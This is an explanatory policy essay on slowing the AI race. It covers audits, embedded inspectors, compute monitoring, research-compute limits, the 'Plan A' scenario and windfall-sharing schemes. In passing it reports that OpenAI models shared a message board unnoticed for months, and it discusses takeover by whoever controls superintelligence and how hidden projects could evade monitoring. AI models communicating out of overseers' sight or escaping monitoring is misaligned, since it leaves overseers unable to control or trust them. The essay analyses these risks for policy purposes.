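| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

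These promises concern a company's safety controls. They don't limit how capable a model the company builds, how much compute it gives to research or how long it uses a model privately. A company could double the speed of its research and still pass an audit of every control, so the Accord would not slow the race in Gan's model.

Auditors could still make a later agreement on speed easier to keep, because they would already know the company's systems and could start checking a limit soon after the company accepted one. Chinese developers have not signed the Accord, so it offers American companies no assurance about them.

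### How could outsiders check restraint?

A promise to slow down gives a rival little assurance unless someone can check it. The easiest check is to have companies report what their unreleased models can do and how much research AI does for them. The Institute for Progress study *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends public reports of this kind. It also calls on Congress to protect employees who reveal problems and to require companies to report serious incidents.

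A company's reports can cover private models that public tests miss, but the company can choose flattering measurements or leave out its best system. It also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Inspectors inside the company could catch more of this. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

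A team as small as METR's at Anthropic can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write, and it may never learn of a project at another site. Inspectors can also check only whether a company keeps the promises it has made. If it hasn't promised to limit its speed, they can confirm that it follows its safety rules while it moves at any speed. A secret military project would probably not admit them.

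Governments can monitor a rival's large computing sites without its consent. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to develop ways of doing this, and officials to track where American chips go. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so its power lines and cooling systems are hard to hide. But if a developer spread the chips over twenty sites, each would need only 7 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres. Splitting up the chips makes it harder to train one large model, but copies of a model can do research at sites far apart.

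Better software also makes a fixed threshold less useful. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 25,000 in a year. Monitors who looked only for sites of the original size would miss it.

A limit on research compute would address speed more directly. A developer might agree to use at most a fifth of its chips for research and the rest for customers. Someone would have to check how the chips were being used, because the same chips can serve both purposes. Suppose a developer has a million chips and reports using 200,000 for research. If it secretly moved 5 per cent of the other 800,000 to research, it would exceed the limit by 40,000 chips, or 20 per cent.

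The boundary between kinds of work is also unclear. A model that writes code for a customer may produce data that its developer uses to train the next model, and an experiment meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable. Even if the developer reports honestly, better software can speed up its research under a fixed limit, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

These checks work better together. Satellite images could tell inspectors which sites to visit, and records from the chips could show whether a company's reports were plausible. None of them would reliably find a small, hidden project with an efficient new method.

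### Preparing to slow down, or publishing everything

Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop tools for verifying restraint before it decides whether to slow AI development. Under their proposal, a consortium led jointly by industry and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test special hardware, hold prize competitions and build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, about a tenth of one per cent of the $70 billion that Anthropic must pay within twelve months.

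In Fist and colleagues' version of pacing, the government would decide in advance which automated research is too dangerous. Developers that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move compute and talent into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Fist and colleagues expect AI could still improve much faster than it does today. They choose measures that would be useful even if the dangers turned out to be small, so a government can adopt them without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

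The same proposal would tighten chip controls and extend the American lead, so it would do little to reduce the reward for being first and might increase it. Fist and colleagues also want the United States and China to prepare ways to check on each other, but China may distrust an offer from a country that is trying to pull further ahead.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, describes a plan to remove the prize for winning the race (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt). In this "Plan A", the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to each other's chips that resembles the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence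 Strategy*.

Larsen and colleagues don't expect the winner of today's race to have much of a lead. They fear that a few months in sole control of superintelligent AI would still be enough for a small group to take over the world. If they are right, rivals can have a reason to race even when followers catch up within months, and stricter safety rules for the leader won't remove that reason.

Public research would also make cheating easier to recognise, because any secret research project would break the rules. But a secret project could use everything that others published and add its own discoveries, and its advantage would be larger the slower everyone else went. Suppose progress is proportional to the compute used for research, and the world limits public research to 10 per cent of all compute. A secret project with 1 per cent would advance 10 per cent faster than everyone else. If the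 world used only 2 per cent, the same project would advance 50 per cent faster, so a deeper slowdown needs better monitoring.

Plan A asks much more of governments than the Institute for Progress does, since the leading country would have to give away its advantage. Larsen and colleagues recommend it but don't predict that it will happen. Having dozens of companies at the frontier would also create more places where someone could misuse the technology or lose control of it.

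Amodei prefers to start with easier agreements. ABC News reports that he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Satellites can help check a missile cap by counting silos, but they can't measure how fast an AI improves itself. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't verify a speed limit.

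### Sharing the gains in advance

Rivals could also agree, before anyone knows who will win, to share the gains, which would make first place less valuable. Under a Windfall Clause, a developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large.

A payment from the winner narrows the gap in value between first and second place twice as much if it goes to the loser rather than to charity, because it also raises the value of coming second. In the earlier example with two countries, first place was worth 100, second place was worth 20, and both countries accelerated. With the same chances of winning and the same shared cost, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the gap falls to 50 or less. If the winner gives 20 to charity, the gap falls from 80 to 60, which isn't enough. If it gives 20 to the loser, first place is worth 80 and second place 40, so the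 gap falls to 40 and both can hold back.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* found that firms could benefit from joining such a clause under a wide range of conditions, and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. But the firms have to believe one another's promises. Once a company has won, it has little reason to pay, and its lead may help it change the rules. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that meant for its non-profit parent, but it abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

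The winner might also avoid a payment based on profits without openly breaking its promise. It could stop selling its AI's work and use the copies for its own projects, gaining power while reporting little profit. Between states, no court could make the winner pay, and a military advantage is hard to divide.

Sharing is more believable if it happens before the race ends, because the loser then already owns part of the winner. If two companies exchanged 20 per cent of their shares today, first place in the example would be worth 84 and second place 36. That gap of 48 is just small enough for both to hold back. Competition authorities would probably object, because companies that own part of each other have less reason to cut prices. Ordinary business can create a similar but weaker tie. Berkowitz notes that Musk's company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so it earns money when Anthropic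 grows.

In a joint project, rivals would do the research together and each keep a copy of the resulting model. A winner can refuse to hand over money later, but it can't easily take back a file its partner already has. The partner with more chips could still run more copies, so the partners might need to share compute as well. They would also have to decide who controls the project, since one management would direct work that several companies used to do separately. Anyone left out would still have a reason to race. If only American companies joined, China might speed up because it saw one larger rival instead of several smaller ones.
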